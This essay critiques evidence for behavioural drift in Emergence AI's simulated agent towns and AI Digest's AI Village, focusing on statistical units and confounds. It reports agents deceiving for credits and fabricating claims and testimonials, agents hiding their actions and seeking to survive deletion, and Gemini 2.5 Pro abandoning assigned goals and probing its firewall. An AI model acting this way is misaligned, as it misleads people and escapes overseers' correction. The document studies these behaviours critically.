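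Repeated runs of the same town would be a better test. If small early differences tend to grow, two towns on the same model should sometimes end up far apart. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each configuration several times and that its broad outcome was consistent across runs. This suggests that the model and the setup affected the broad outcome more than small early accidents did.

The Gemini town shows how the choice of measure can affect an apparent trend. Akkil and colleagues describe its crimes as accumulating almost in a straight line, which implies a steady rate. Yet the classifier's raw count rose from an average of 37 flags a day in the first eight calendar days to 80 a day in the last nine. That count includes failed attempts and memories of earlier crimes. Agents have more past crimes to mention as the run continues, so the count can rise even if they commit crimes at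 the same rate.

Akkil and colleagues also claim in the blog that agent societies reach tipping points, where coordination either emerges fully or collapses at once. In the paper, they make the milder claim that the towns settled into a few distinct outcomes instead of spreading along a scale. Five towns are too few to establish this, and they gave each town its own label. The labels also overlap. They define a town as collapsed if fewer than half of its original agents are still operating before the fifteen days end. By that definition, the GPT-5-mini town, labeled "dysfunction," and the mixed town, labeled "complexity," both collapsed.

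### What changed within an agent

The paper's most detailed example of change in one agent is Kade. In the Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and three are far too few to establish that Kade's rate of violations changed.

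The two versions of Kade had also faced different situations. The Claude town had no arson, so its Kade never responded to losing a home. A fresh Kade might have retaliated the same way on the first morning. Describing the fires on the same day to copies of Kade with and without its ten days of memory could have tested this. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, had the same neighbors and committed no violations.

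Akkil gave Shaastra a more general explanation, that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour and that crimes spread in the same way. The magazine presented this as the reason the Claude agents behaved differently in the mixed town. But an effect seen over an hour is too brief to count as value drift. Kade's case also fits the explanation poorly, because Kade retaliated against the arsonist instead of turning on someone else.

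The deceptions in the Claude town are a stronger hint of change over time. The classifier flagged nothing there for the first nine days, so all 18 verified deceptions date from the tenth day or later. Nearly all were false pleas for credits. The agents may have come to care less about honesty, but credits may also have become scarcer, or one agent may have discovered that begging worked. The deceptions occurred in only about six episodes, so one agent's new habit could account for much of the pattern. The same memory comparison, with credits equally scarce on both sides, would help separate these explanations.

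The study did not repeat probes at fixed dates or include a frozen control. The towns also had live news and internet access, which Akkil and colleagues acknowledge makes it impossible to trace long-term behavior to any single internal process. They note that the platform can switch off these inputs for more controlled experiments.

### Several runs, one reported

The authors ran each configuration several times, but the paper presents only one "representative" run for each. It does not state how many runs there were, how the authors chose the one to present, or how much the numbers varied between runs. Readers cannot tell whether the Claude town usually had no crimes or whether the Grok agents usually died within four days. The authors promise to release logs, but only for the representative runs.

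Akkil and colleagues ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models or a ranking of them. They add that all the towns had the same ten roles and that flagship models might behave differently. They are less careful when defining their crime indicator, where they make a causal claim by attributing a high count under identical rules to the model and not to the environment.

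The blog also disclaims causal conclusions, but its claims go well beyond the paper's. It describes Claude agents as committing crimes, while the paper's breakdown lists violations for only one of them, Kade. It suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms to compete or survive, while the paper reports a slight increase to 0.04%. The blog concludes from the supposed tipping points that monitoring and intervening may be too slow. The paper suggests nearly the opposite, that the first days may give enough warning to intervene.

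The blog also reports a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability, based on the Gemini town, which it describes as both the most violent and the richest in ideas. The paper classifies the same town's output as "shared hallucination" because its elaborate stories had no basis in the town's records. Even if that output were creative, one town would be weak evidence for a trade-off.

Another episode in the blog looks more like a change in an agent's goals. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as the only remaining act "that preserves coherence." Verdict relayed the company's description of the vote as a "first recorded instance" of an agent choosing to end itself. Mira voted this way even though its prompt made living part of its ultimate goal. But the vote followed a breakdown in the town's government and in Mira's relationships, and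 there is no earlier vote in the same circumstances to compare it with.

### Coverage and outside comment

Much of the press accepted the company's interpretation without question. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, repeated the blog's figures in Fortune under a headline calling Claude the safest. The blog had not mentioned the ledger audit, so readers at the time had no indication that the Claude town ranked highest for verified deception.

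According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers believe the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Grok agents, which began fighting within hours. In November, *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) reported that the researchers attributed the changes in behavior to normative drift. In the paper, normative drift is the name of the pattern, so it cannot also be the cause.

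The newsletter AI Governance Lead published a more critical outside assessment a few days after the results came out. It called the project a genuine advance in testing groups of agents over long periods, but pointed out that the company had designed the tools and incentives, that each town had only ten agents, that chance affected the results, and that no independent party had audited them. The wording of the prompts supports the first concern, since the town offered agents the means to commit crimes and some encouragement to use them.

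### A second season with staged shocks

Emergence AI began a second season on June 29, 2026, according to JDN's interview with its chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). The characters and roles stayed the same, with ten agents in each town. The company added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral to the four original families and introduced unexpected "black swan" events.

The company published results in September. They covered seven towns over 16 days, with events that included phishing attacks and disinformation, 杨 (Yang) reported in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. According to the company, agents also gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers struggled to understand, and tried to hide what they were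 doing. When they believed that people might end the experiment, some explored ways to survive deletion.

The researchers said that the agents kept adapting as they interacted, but the staged shocks also changed the agents' situation. Comparing the two seasons would not isolate the effect of the shocks, because the company also changed which models it used. The company could isolate that effect by running two towns on the same model and staging a shock in only one.

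## Why thousands of actions can amount to one observation

Akkil and colleagues logged 70,489 actions in Emergence AI's first season, but for the claim that neighbors changed how Claude agents behave, those actions amount to two observations, one of a mixed town and one of a Claude town. Two identical towns can diverge by chance, and a long log from each doesn't show how far apart they can drift. Two towns that differed only in a staged shock would make a cleaner comparison than Emergence AI's two seasons, but there would still be only one town on each side of the comparison.

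### Why actions in one town are not independent

Most statistical tests assume that observations are independent, as coin tosses are, meaning that one outcome doesn't help predict another under the same conditions. An agent's actions don't meet this assumption, because a single event can enter its memory and influence many later choices.

For example, Kade's threat and two thefts in the mixed town appear in the log as three violations. As evidence about Claude agents, they are closer to one observation, because all three were one agent's response to Flora's fires.

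Agents in the same town also depend on each other. Flora's fires led to Kade's thefts, and all ten agents live under the same laws and read the same public billboard. An early fire or a failed vote can shift all the agents' behavior in the same direction. The independent unit is therefore the run, meaning one town's whole history from its starting state.

Smaller units can count as separate observations when experimenters keep them independent. In the same-day memory comparison, each copy of an agent answers the probe separately, so a thousand trials give a thousand observations. They would measure the effect of Kade's memory very precisely. But that memory came from one town, and no number of trials can show whether Kade would have come out of a second mixed town with a similar memory.

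### Kade's three violations, counted four ways

Akkil and colleagues report that Claude agents committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions in the mixed town and none in the Claude town. If Claude agents misbehaved at the same rate in both towns, how likely is it that all three violations would fall in the mixed town?

If every action were independent, the answer would depend only on the mixed town's share of all the Claude agents' actions. The paper doesn't give the Claude town's total, so assume that it was five times as large, or about 41,000. The mixed town then has one-sixth of the actions, and the chance is

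(1/6)³ ≈ 0.005

Researchers commonly treat a chance below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so this looks convincing. Other plausible totals for the Claude town also give a chance below 0.05. If all ten agents there were as active as Kade, who took 1,826 actions, the total was about 18,000 and the chance is 0.03. Subtracting rough estimates for the other four towns from the 70,489 logged actions gives a total of about 36,000 and a chance of 0.006.

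The result is much more sensitive to the choice of unit.

| Unit | Mixed town | Claude town | Chance that every violation falls in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by all Claude agents | 3 in 8,168 | 0 in about 41,000 (assumed) | 0.005 |
| Actions by Kade | 3 in 4,122 | 0 in 1,826 | 0.33 |
| Claude agents | 1 of 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.17 |
| Towns | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | No test possible |

Comparing Kade only with itself across the two towns holds its role constant, which matters because Kade is prompted to take risks that other agents avoid. Kade took 69% of its actions in the mixed town. Even if all its actions were independent, three violations would all fall there by chance about a third of the time.

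If we count agents instead of acts, Kade's three acts become one observation, that Kade broke the rules at least once. Two of the twelve Claude agents in the two towns lived in the mixed town, so a single offender would be there by chance one time in six. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats Kade and Lovely as independent although they lived through the same fires.

If each town counts as one observation, the comparison is between one mixed town and one Claude town. To judge whether they differ by more than chance, a researcher needs to know how much two mixed towns would differ from each other, and there is only one mixed town.

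The Gemini agents show how much one agent can affect a model's average. Akkil and colleagues describe the fall in the agents' violation rate, from 5.3% to 4.2%, as modest suppression. But the mixed town had only three Gemini agents, with rates of 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. Without Flora, the group's rate would have fallen further, to about 3%, but without Mira it would have risen to about 6%.

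### How much a longer log adds

Statisticians use the design effect to estimate how much information a group of related observations contains:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of observations in each group and r is the correlation between two observations from the same group. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that the group is worth. That number falls from m when the observations are independent (r = 0) to 1 when they are all alike (r = 1).

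The Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions. If r is only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 8,167 × 0.01, or about 83, so the actions provide as much information as about 99 independent ones. If r is 0.1, they provide as much as about ten.

A longer run would barely help. With r at 0.01, doubling the number of actions raises their equivalent in independent observations from 98.8 to 99.4, and the limit is 1/r, or 100, however many actions are logged. A second town would add about 99 more. Longer runs can't replace repeated runs, but they are still necessary for showing that a change lasts.

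The formula assumes that any two actions in a run are equally related, but an agent's actions within the same hour probably have more in common than actions a week apart. A larger difficulty is that estimating r for towns requires comparing several runs of the same configuration, and Akkil and colleagues present only one run of each configuration.

### The fewest runs that can show a difference

A permutation test needs a minimum number of runs to produce a low p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the type of town makes no difference. Suppose a company runs three mixed towns and three Claude towns, and the Claude agents commit more violations in every mixed town than in any Claude town. If the type of town made no difference, any three of the six runs could equally well have been labeled "mixed". There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six.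 Only one puts the three highest counts in the mixed towns, and one other puts them all in the Claude towns. A two-sided test counts both, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

| Runs of each type | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs of each type, the p-value stays above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the results separate the two types perfectly. With four of each, it can fall to 0.029, but only if the separation is perfect. If Claude agents broke the rules in three of four mixed towns and in none of four Claude towns, comparing the number of towns with an offender would give a p-value of 0.14.

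### When a few runs are enough

Akkil and colleagues can reasonably reply to much of this that the broad outcomes were consistent when they ran each configuration several times. If "several" means at least four, and every Grok town died out while every Claude town kept its whole population, the difference is statistically significant even under the permutation test.

Very large differences can also be convincing with fewer runs. Suppose two Grok towns had 180 and 200 crimes and two Claude towns had none. The permutation test's p-value could not go below 0.33, because the test uses only the order of the labels and makes no assumption about how much towns normally vary. Welch's t-test, which assumes variation follows a bell curve, would give about 0.03. Two runs per model can't confirm that assumption, but most readers would accept that a gap of at least 180 crimes is unlikely to be chance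 when runs of the same model differ by at most 20.

This reply supports the claim that the models behave differently. It offers much less support for normative drift among Claude agents, because that claim rests on a difference of three violations against none, and a specific count like this could vary between runs. A second mixed town might have had the same broad outcome with no violations by Claude agents, or with thirty.

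The Grok agents' violation rate fell much further, which makes a real effect more plausible. They committed ten violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at the Grok town's 4.6% rate. A few repeat runs might be enough to confirm a difference that large. But one agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten violations, and a single run can't show whether Grok agents usually commit so few in mixed towns.

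### The missing 115 crimes

Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes in the mixed town in their blog but 237 in the paper's breakdown, and they do not explain the difference. This uncertainty makes it harder to compare a new run with the published one.

Akkil and colleagues use a wider definition of crime in the project's repository, one that includes intimidation. Counting intimidation could explain the difference only if the breakdown leaves out threats by the other agents, since it already counts Kade's.

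Arson may explain part of it, but using the appendix's count of 56 fires by Flora instead of 28 would still leave 87 crimes unexplained. The count of 28 may be too low. On the tenth day, Kade accused Flora of burning 27 buildings, and the appendix lists 12 more fires by Flora on the twelfth. That would make 39, although Kade may have miscounted and some of the 12 may have been failed attempts.

The gap hardly affects the Claude comparison, since the appendix separately confirms that Kade committed only three violations. It could reverse the Gemini comparison. The three Gemini agents committed 219 violations in roughly 5,200 actions, and about 60 more would raise their rate to the Gemini town's 5.3%. They committed more than nine-tenths of the crimes in the breakdown, so they may well have committed most of the missing ones. In that case the suppression would disappear, unless the Gemini town's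 rate needs a similar correction.

### Did crime in the mixed town level off?

Akkil and colleagues plot crime as a running total to keep bursts and plateaus visible. A running total can never fall, and it can flatten because agents behave better or because fewer agents are left to commit crimes.

The mixed town's total rose quickly and then leveled off. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had reached saturation or that the population had begun to restrain itself. On their blog, they give a simpler explanation, writing that the total stopped at 352 "when 7 of the agents died."

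A rate per living agent-day separates these possibilities better:

crimes in a period ÷ sum of the number of agents alive on each day of the period

The Grok agents probably committed more crimes per agent-day than the Gemini agents, although the Grok town had 183 crimes and the Gemini town had 683. Ten Gemini agents lived for fifteen days, or 150 agent-days, and committed 4.6 crimes per agent-day. If all ten Grok agents had lived for four days, their rate would also have been 4.6, but some probably died earlier, which would make their true rate higher.

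The calculation for the mixed town requires the date of each death, which neither the paper nor the blog gives. Suppose all ten agents lived from March 29, the first date in the log, through April 8, and three lived on through April 14. Before the deaths, the town had 352 crimes in 110 agent-days, or 3.2 per agent-day. At that rate, the three survivors would have committed about 58 more crimes in their remaining 18 agent-days. The published total stayed flat, so the smaller population alone would not explain the plateau if all the agents were equally violent.

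Flora and Mira committed 91% of the crimes in the breakdown, so the plateau depends heavily on when those two stopped acting. Mira's removal by vote most likely happened in this town. The blog lists it among behaviors that appeared only after weeks, and no other town both lost agents and lasted more than a week.

The survivors were probably peaceful from the start. Kade and Lovely appear to have been two of the three, because they published a letter welcoming a possible new resident to the depleted town. Together they committed three violations in the whole run. Blackbox committed nine, and every other agent except Flora and Mira committed four or fewer. If the third survivor was neither Flora nor Mira, the three survivors committed at most 12 violations in total. Even if all 12 came before April 9, the three would have added only six or seven more by continuing at the same rate. The total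 could therefore have almost stopped rising without any survivor becoming more restrained.

The surviving agents also had fewer opportunities to commit crimes. Punching, threatening and stealing require another agent nearby, and the number of possible pairs falls from 45 with ten agents to 3 with three. An agent just as inclined to punch its neighbors would have had fewer targets. To show that an agent had become more restrained, a researcher would have to follow one survivor and check whether it committed fewer crimes when it had similar provocations and opportunities.

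The timing of the plateau is also uncertain. *Five Worlds, Five Fates* (Tyl, 2026) describes the company's graph as spiking around April 8 and then stopping at 352. The pattern is different under the paper's classifier, which also counts failed attempts, deception and mentions of earlier crimes.

| Dates in the mixed town | Actions flagged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 29 to April 7 | 248 | 25 |
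| April 8 | 162 | 162 |
| April 9 to 12 | 187 | 47 |
| April 13 and 14 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the four days after the supposed plateau began, the classifier flagged almost twice as many actions a day as it had before April 8. Many of the flagged actions could be agents writing about old crimes. Flora's 12 fires are harder to dismiss. They happened on the twelfth day, which was April 9 if the count starts on March 29, so a total that stopped on April 8 could not include them.

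The deaths may also have come later than the blog implies. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of aggression in the town that covered five agents. If those were the agents still alive, two of them died later. The sudden drop after April 12 would fit the loss of one or two very active offenders, but without the dates of the deaths this is a guess.

### What publishing all the runs would settle

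Complete logs from the published runs would resolve most of the problems with the counts. They would show which acts make up the 352 crimes, how many actions the Claude agents took in their own town, and when each agent died. A June 2026 version of the project's repository lists the release of the logs as "coming soon."

Only the other runs could show how much towns vary. Instead of releasing them in full, Akkil and colleagues could publish a table with a row for each agent in each run, giving its model, number of actions, violations by type, and date of death. Readers could then see whether Claude agents broke the rules in every mixed town or only in the one presented, whether Kade did so only after someone burned its home, and whether Flora always became an arsonist. With several runs of each type, researchers could estimate r and work out how much evidence each new town adds.

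If Claude agents broke the rules in most mixed towns and in no Claude-only town, there would be much stronger evidence that their neighbors influenced their behavior. Showing that the agents' values had changed would still require the same-day memory comparison.

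## A shared village of agents that has run since April 2025

The AI Village has also run only once, but for far longer than any of Emergence AI's towns. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents. By November 2026 one agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been active for more than 2,000 hours. A run of that length can show whether a change in an agent lasts. But almost everything about the agent's situation can also change in that time, including its goals, the other agents and its working hours.

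### How the Village works

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, and Google and GitHub accounts, and all the agents share a group chat. *How the AI Village works*, an explainer by Binksmith from June 2026, describes the loop that runs them. After each action, such as clicking, typing or posting in the chat, the server takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt. The prompt contains the screenshot, the staff's description of the situation, the agent's memory, recent chat messages, and the agent's latest actions and thoughts.

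About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to note down whatever it wants to keep, adds the note to the end of the agent's memory, and starts a new session. When the memory exceeds a maximum length, the agent has to write a shorter version. The staff encourage agents to keep as much as they can, and the scaffold rejects versions that are too short. An agent that tested this limit in May 2026 found a minimum of 7,500 characters, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

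Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 358,414 actions on its computer by November 2026, according to AI Digest's regularly updated profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. At 40 actions a session, that is about 9,000 additions to its memory, compared with about five rounds of reflection for an agent in Smallville. Mistakes therefore have many chances to carry forward. Kozobarich explains that a conclusion such as "that issue has been resolved" can survive repeated summaries after the doubts about it and the reasoning behind it have disappeared.

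Agents also forget things outright. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. A researcher who counted only tweets might conclude that the agent had lost interest in the public.

Even when a rule stays in memory, the agent may not follow it. On May 25, 2026, the staff asked the agents to spend the day improving their memories. Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent other agents duplicate feedback even though its memory contained a rule meant to prevent this. Many agents moved most of their notes to GitHub that day, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its memory file by 95%. A snapshot of the memory files alone would miss the notes on GitHub.

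### What changed while the agents ran

AI Digest keeps a public timeline of the Village, and the organizers' blog posts fill in later changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Four agents run for two hours each weekday, and viewers can post in the chat |
| April 15 to 24, 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replace GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| May 22 and 23, 2025 | o4-mini replaces GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 replaces o4-mini a day later |
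| Summer 2025 | The staff close the chat to viewers |
| July 18, 2025 | The day grows to three hours |
| August 18, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4 leaves and Claude Sonnet 4.5 joins |
| October 2025 | The day grows to four hours, Claude Haiku 4.5 joins and Grok 4 leaves |
| Winter of 2025–26 | New instructions tell agents not to send strangers unsolicited messages |
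| By May 25, 2026 | The staff have split the agents between two chat rooms, one for the most capable models and one for the rest |
| By July 3, 2026 | The day has grown to eight hours |
| Late August 2026 | The main Village has 27 agents, and a separate one with 11 agents is open to human visitors |

The goals changed even more often. The agents worked on 16 goals between April and December 2025, including raising money for charity, taking personality tests and reducing global poverty. By June 2026 they usually got a new goal every Monday. If an agent contacts many strangers in one month and none in the next, the reason may be that its goal changed, for example from running a fundraiser to playing in a chess tournament.

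Because the working day grew from two hours to eight, counts of false claims, like the towns' crime totals, are comparable only as rates.

It is uncertain when the chat closed to viewers. Binksmith writes that they could use it until August 2025, but according to the organizers' review of that year, it closed midway through a merchandise-selling contest that ran from June 26 to July 16. The date matters because viewers had helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. If agents became more focused in late July, the cause could be the viewers' absence or something in the agents.

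Changes to the scaffold are harder to date. Binksmith says the team is constantly trying to improve it, and agents have gained automatic nudges when they sit idle and a tool for searching the Village's history. Gemini agents receive an extra instruction to look up a button's coordinates before clicking on it. Anyone studying whether a Gemini agent misclicks less often over time would need to know when the staff added that instruction.

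### Better agents at the end of 2025

In February 2026 the organizers, who blog as AI Village, reviewed the project's first nine months. Agents in early 2025 often fabricated information, got stuck or got distracted, while late-2025 agents tended to be more truthful and to stay on task longer. A reader could conclude that months in the Village had made the agents more honest and persistent.

But the review compares different models. It contrasts OpenAI's o3, which abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated a phone and a budget, with GPT-5.2, which has done neither. It also contrasts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often expressed despair and gave up, with Gemini 3 Pro, which kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked side by side. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, while 3.7 Sonnet played 8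 matches and built 8 exhibits.

The improvement is a cohort change, meaning a shift in a group's average behavior because newer models joined or older ones left. Suppose four agents each make false claims in 20% of their reports, and that rate never changes. By winter, two of them have left and eight newer agents have joined, each making false claims in 5% of its reports. The group's average has fallen from 20% to 8%, although no agent has become more honest.

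The organizers reasonably use the comparison as evidence that models are improving quickly. Their finding that the agents' "self-models are evolving" is easier to misread. They base it on early agents sometimes mistaking themselves for humans and later ones more often assuming they were in a test. Their example of a later agent is Gemini 3 Pro, which arrived near the end of the year.

A researcher looking for drift would instead follow the agents that stayed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the village for most of 2025. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in November 2025, reports that during the summer's merchandise contest it falsely claimed to have sent outreach emails and set up web pages. That fall, it promoted a puzzle game with invented testimonials and user numbers. The two tasks are too different to establish a trend in its honesty in either direction.

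Individual agents also changed during the puzzle campaign. Several Claude agents emailed journalists and podcast hosts about the game. Most were accurate at first but started making things up after about five to ten emails. Claude Opus 4.1 came to insist that many teachers were already using the game in class. The model, the game and the kind of recipient stayed the same, so an agent's early and later emails are more comparable than agents' behavior in spring and winter.

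Still, the change occurred over only a few days and in one kind of task. An agent that can see its earlier emails may also build on their wording, so each exaggeration becomes the starting point for the next. Researchers could test this by asking fresh instances to write the twentieth email, some with the first nineteen in view and some without.

In an earlier campaign, forgetting could not fully explain the false claims. The charity Heifer International had declined to use a benefits screening tool the agents had built, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the reply was "social proof." Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, although Opus's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's more flattering version. The organizers found no stated intent to deceive and suggested that Opus held two contradictory beliefs without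 noticing.

### What 64 stated intentions can show

Because of these false claims, the organizers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for intentional deception. They found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something, such as a web address or an action it had never taken, and then did so.

In November 2025, the organizers wrote that they had not noticed any such cases. Three months later they reported 64. They had searched systematically in the meantime and may have found cases they had missed before, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the agents started to lie over the winter.

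The published total is also not broken down by date, so it cannot show whether stated deception became more or less common. Even with dates, there might be too few cases to tell, since 64 cases across the 19 models that took part in 2025 average between three and four per model. Suppose one agent had ten cases, with three in the first half of its stay and seven in the second. If it produced the same number of summaries in each half and the cases were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

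The summaries may also misrepresent the reasoning. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, February 2026) describes a sudden change in the logs of both Gemini agents. The logs took on a relaxed tone, with swearing and frequent use of the phrase "easy peasy," while the agents' chat messages and memories remained as dramatic as before. Kozobarich and Horwitz, who are not affiliated with the project, suspect that a separate, smaller model was writing the summaries. If so, a new summarizer could raise or lower the number of stated intentions without any change in the agent.

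It could also mislead readers about an agent's character. TIME (2026) reported that Gemini had called two competitors "smug bastards" in its log. Kozobarich and Horwitz point out that in the chat, Gemini had congratulated the agents that were ahead. The insult may have been the summarizer's wording.

The count leaves out deception that an agent never announces. For example, the organizers found no statement of intent behind the Claude agents' invented testimonials. A fall in the count could mean that agents had become more honest, or only that they wrote less about what they were doing.

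### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro offers the Village's strongest evidence of change in one agent, because it has kept the same model name and a continuous memory since April 24, 2025. During the merchandise contest that summer, it never managed to list a product. It kept misclicking and blamed the system. According to the organizers, it recorded these errors in its memory and came to assume that each new misclick was also a bug. For two weeks it was convinced it was trapped, and it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help." The staff fixed its computer and talked it through the episode.

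By late 2025 Gemini had coined names for its problems, including "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell," and had once led the other agents in a week-long debugging session that documented 26 supposed bugs. Binksmith then told the agents that most of these problems were user error. Gemini recorded the event in its memory as a reset on Day 252 (December 9) and described the failures it had named as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes."

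That correction did not last. On May 25, 2026, Gemini reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack," which was probably an ordinary disk problem. In its 2026 "Hostile Environment Manifesto," it claimed to have "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary working through the system. By the third week of June, it was ignoring the game it was supposed to play and trying to install Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, to publish the manifesto there.

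On June 22 the staff gave all the other agents the goal of helping Gemini. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reproduces the message, which allowed the others to take over Gemini's computer remotely and asked them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real." Fifteen agents joined in. Gemini first asked for help breaking through a network blockade and began looking for ways to dismantle its firewall.

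The other agents persuaded Gemini to test the connection first. GPT-5.4 found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the blocked connections on Gemini's screen were normal firewall behavior. Gemini then fetched a web page from the command line and simulated a software installation, and both worked. It wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and retracted its theory of a hostile adversary.

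AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reported on July 3 that the correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini had also started working on the Village's goals again, though no more successfully than before, and the organizers wrote that "instead of everything being a delusion, everything is now a bug."

AI Digest's profile of Gemini, which a Claude model summarized and which may contain errors, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long," but doesn't date the relapse. From July, Gemini wrote novels and thousands of poems, with Claude Opus 4.8 acting as its publisher. In November it twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished, because it had misread a command's output. The profile also says that Gemini still blames its tools before checking, although some of its technical difficulties were real.

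### Belief, values or a trait of the model

At least three explanations fit Gemini's record. It may have acquired a false belief that its computer was under attack. Its values may have changed, so that exposing the adversary came to matter more to it than the assigned goals. Or it may always have tended to blame the system for its own mistakes, in which case the same behavior would appear wherever it had to use a computer for long.

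The intervention favors the first explanation over the second. Once the tests had contradicted its theory, Gemini returned to the Village's goals. An agent that had come to value the struggle for its own sake would have had less reason to stop. The evidence is imperfect because the staff changed several things at once. They gave Gemini fifteen helpers and a new goal, and the day ended with Hyphanet installed and Gemini's retraction published on it. They also didn't leave a second copy of Gemini alone for comparison, so Gemini might have dropped the theory anyway when the next goal arrived.

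The best argument for changed values is that Gemini repeatedly gave up its assigned task. In the chess tournament, it asked the staff for help with supposed bugs, and they suggested working around them. TIME reported that it called this "deeply disappointing," quit, and appointed itself the village historian. Quitting is stronger evidence than the bitter comments in its log because it is a choice and doesn't depend on a summarizer. But an agent with unchanged values might also quit a game it believed was impossible to play.

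A lasting trait would explain why Gemini keeps blaming its computer. It began doing so within its first few months, and did so again after corrections in December and June. Kozobarich and Horwitz found a similar sense of persecution in Gemini 3 Pro, a different model with its own memory. When staff corrected that agent's bug reports, it asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. None could be reproduced, and the agent later recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself.

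Gemini 3 Pro is an imperfect comparison, however, because it joined a Village where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been complaining for months. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, even the Claude agents gradually came to share its suspicions. Observers also disagree about Gemini 3 Pro, and the organizers' review describes it as the agent that persists through setbacks without distress.

Two tests on copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would distinguish between the three explanations. The first would give a fresh instance a computer with a small button that it often misses. The second would give a copy with Gemini's memory from June 21 proof that the computer works, then let it choose between playing the assigned game and documenting attacks.

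| Explanation | Fresh instance after repeated misclicks | Copy with the June 21 memory, shown that the computer works |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Suspects its own aim | Returns to the game |
| Changed values | Suspects its own aim | Continues to document attacks |
| Standing trait | Reports a bug | Returns to the game, but reports a new bug after its next misclicks |

The events after June 22 resemble the bottom right cell. The most likely explanation therefore combines the first and third, in which the model tends to blame the system and, through its memory, a series of such complaints became a theory about an adversary. The model kept this tendency after the other agents corrected the theory.

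In their February review, the organizers asked whether a fresh Gemini would develop the same pattern or whether it depended on this agent's history, but that test is still missing. They had already used fresh memories to study o3, which often invented placeholder data and later forgot that it was fake. When they started o3 with an empty memory and asked it to create a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. Months in the Village were therefore not necessary for at least the first part of that habit, inventing the data.

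For Gemini, the closest substitutes are self-descriptions. It answered a questionnaire for its profile in a direct conversation outside the Village, and the answers contain nothing about a hostile environment. But the questions were about its tastes and wishes, and none asked it to explain a misbehaving button. Kozobarich and Horwitz showed their essay to another Gemini model, which replied that given the right context it would "probably" have become a "Bug Czar" too, though a model's guess about itself is weak evidence of what it would do.

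### The claim of compounding misalignment

A guest post on AI Digest's site calls Gemini 2.5 Pro "a Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment." In late August 2026, AI Village cited an analysis, apparently the same post, that attributed the model's misalignment to despair.

The village's other agents did not resort to desperate strategies even when asked to reduce global poverty and suffering. The organizers suggest that this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for succeeding. Gemini has trouble with easy and hard tasks alike, so working as a long-running agent may be an impossible task for it. On the organizers' account, repeated failure led Gemini to despair, and despair led it to abandon its goals.

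Gemini's history fits that sequence. The problem could also compound through its memory, since each recorded bug made Gemini more likely to interpret the next failure as a bug. But the same sequence would appear if Gemini had blamed its tools at the same rate throughout and its memory had only made the complaints more elaborate. To show compounding, a researcher would need to find that Gemini is more likely to abandon a fixed task when given later snapshots of its memory than when given earlier ones.

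"Despair" is also an interpretation of Gemini's writing. A simpler version of the argument doesn't need despair, because an agent that believes its computer is sabotaged has a reason to stop using it normally, whatever its emotional state. The two versions suggest different remedies. If the belief is the problem, successful tests should be enough, as they seemed to be on June 22. But Gemini should relapse until someone fixes its clicking if the problem is repeated failure.

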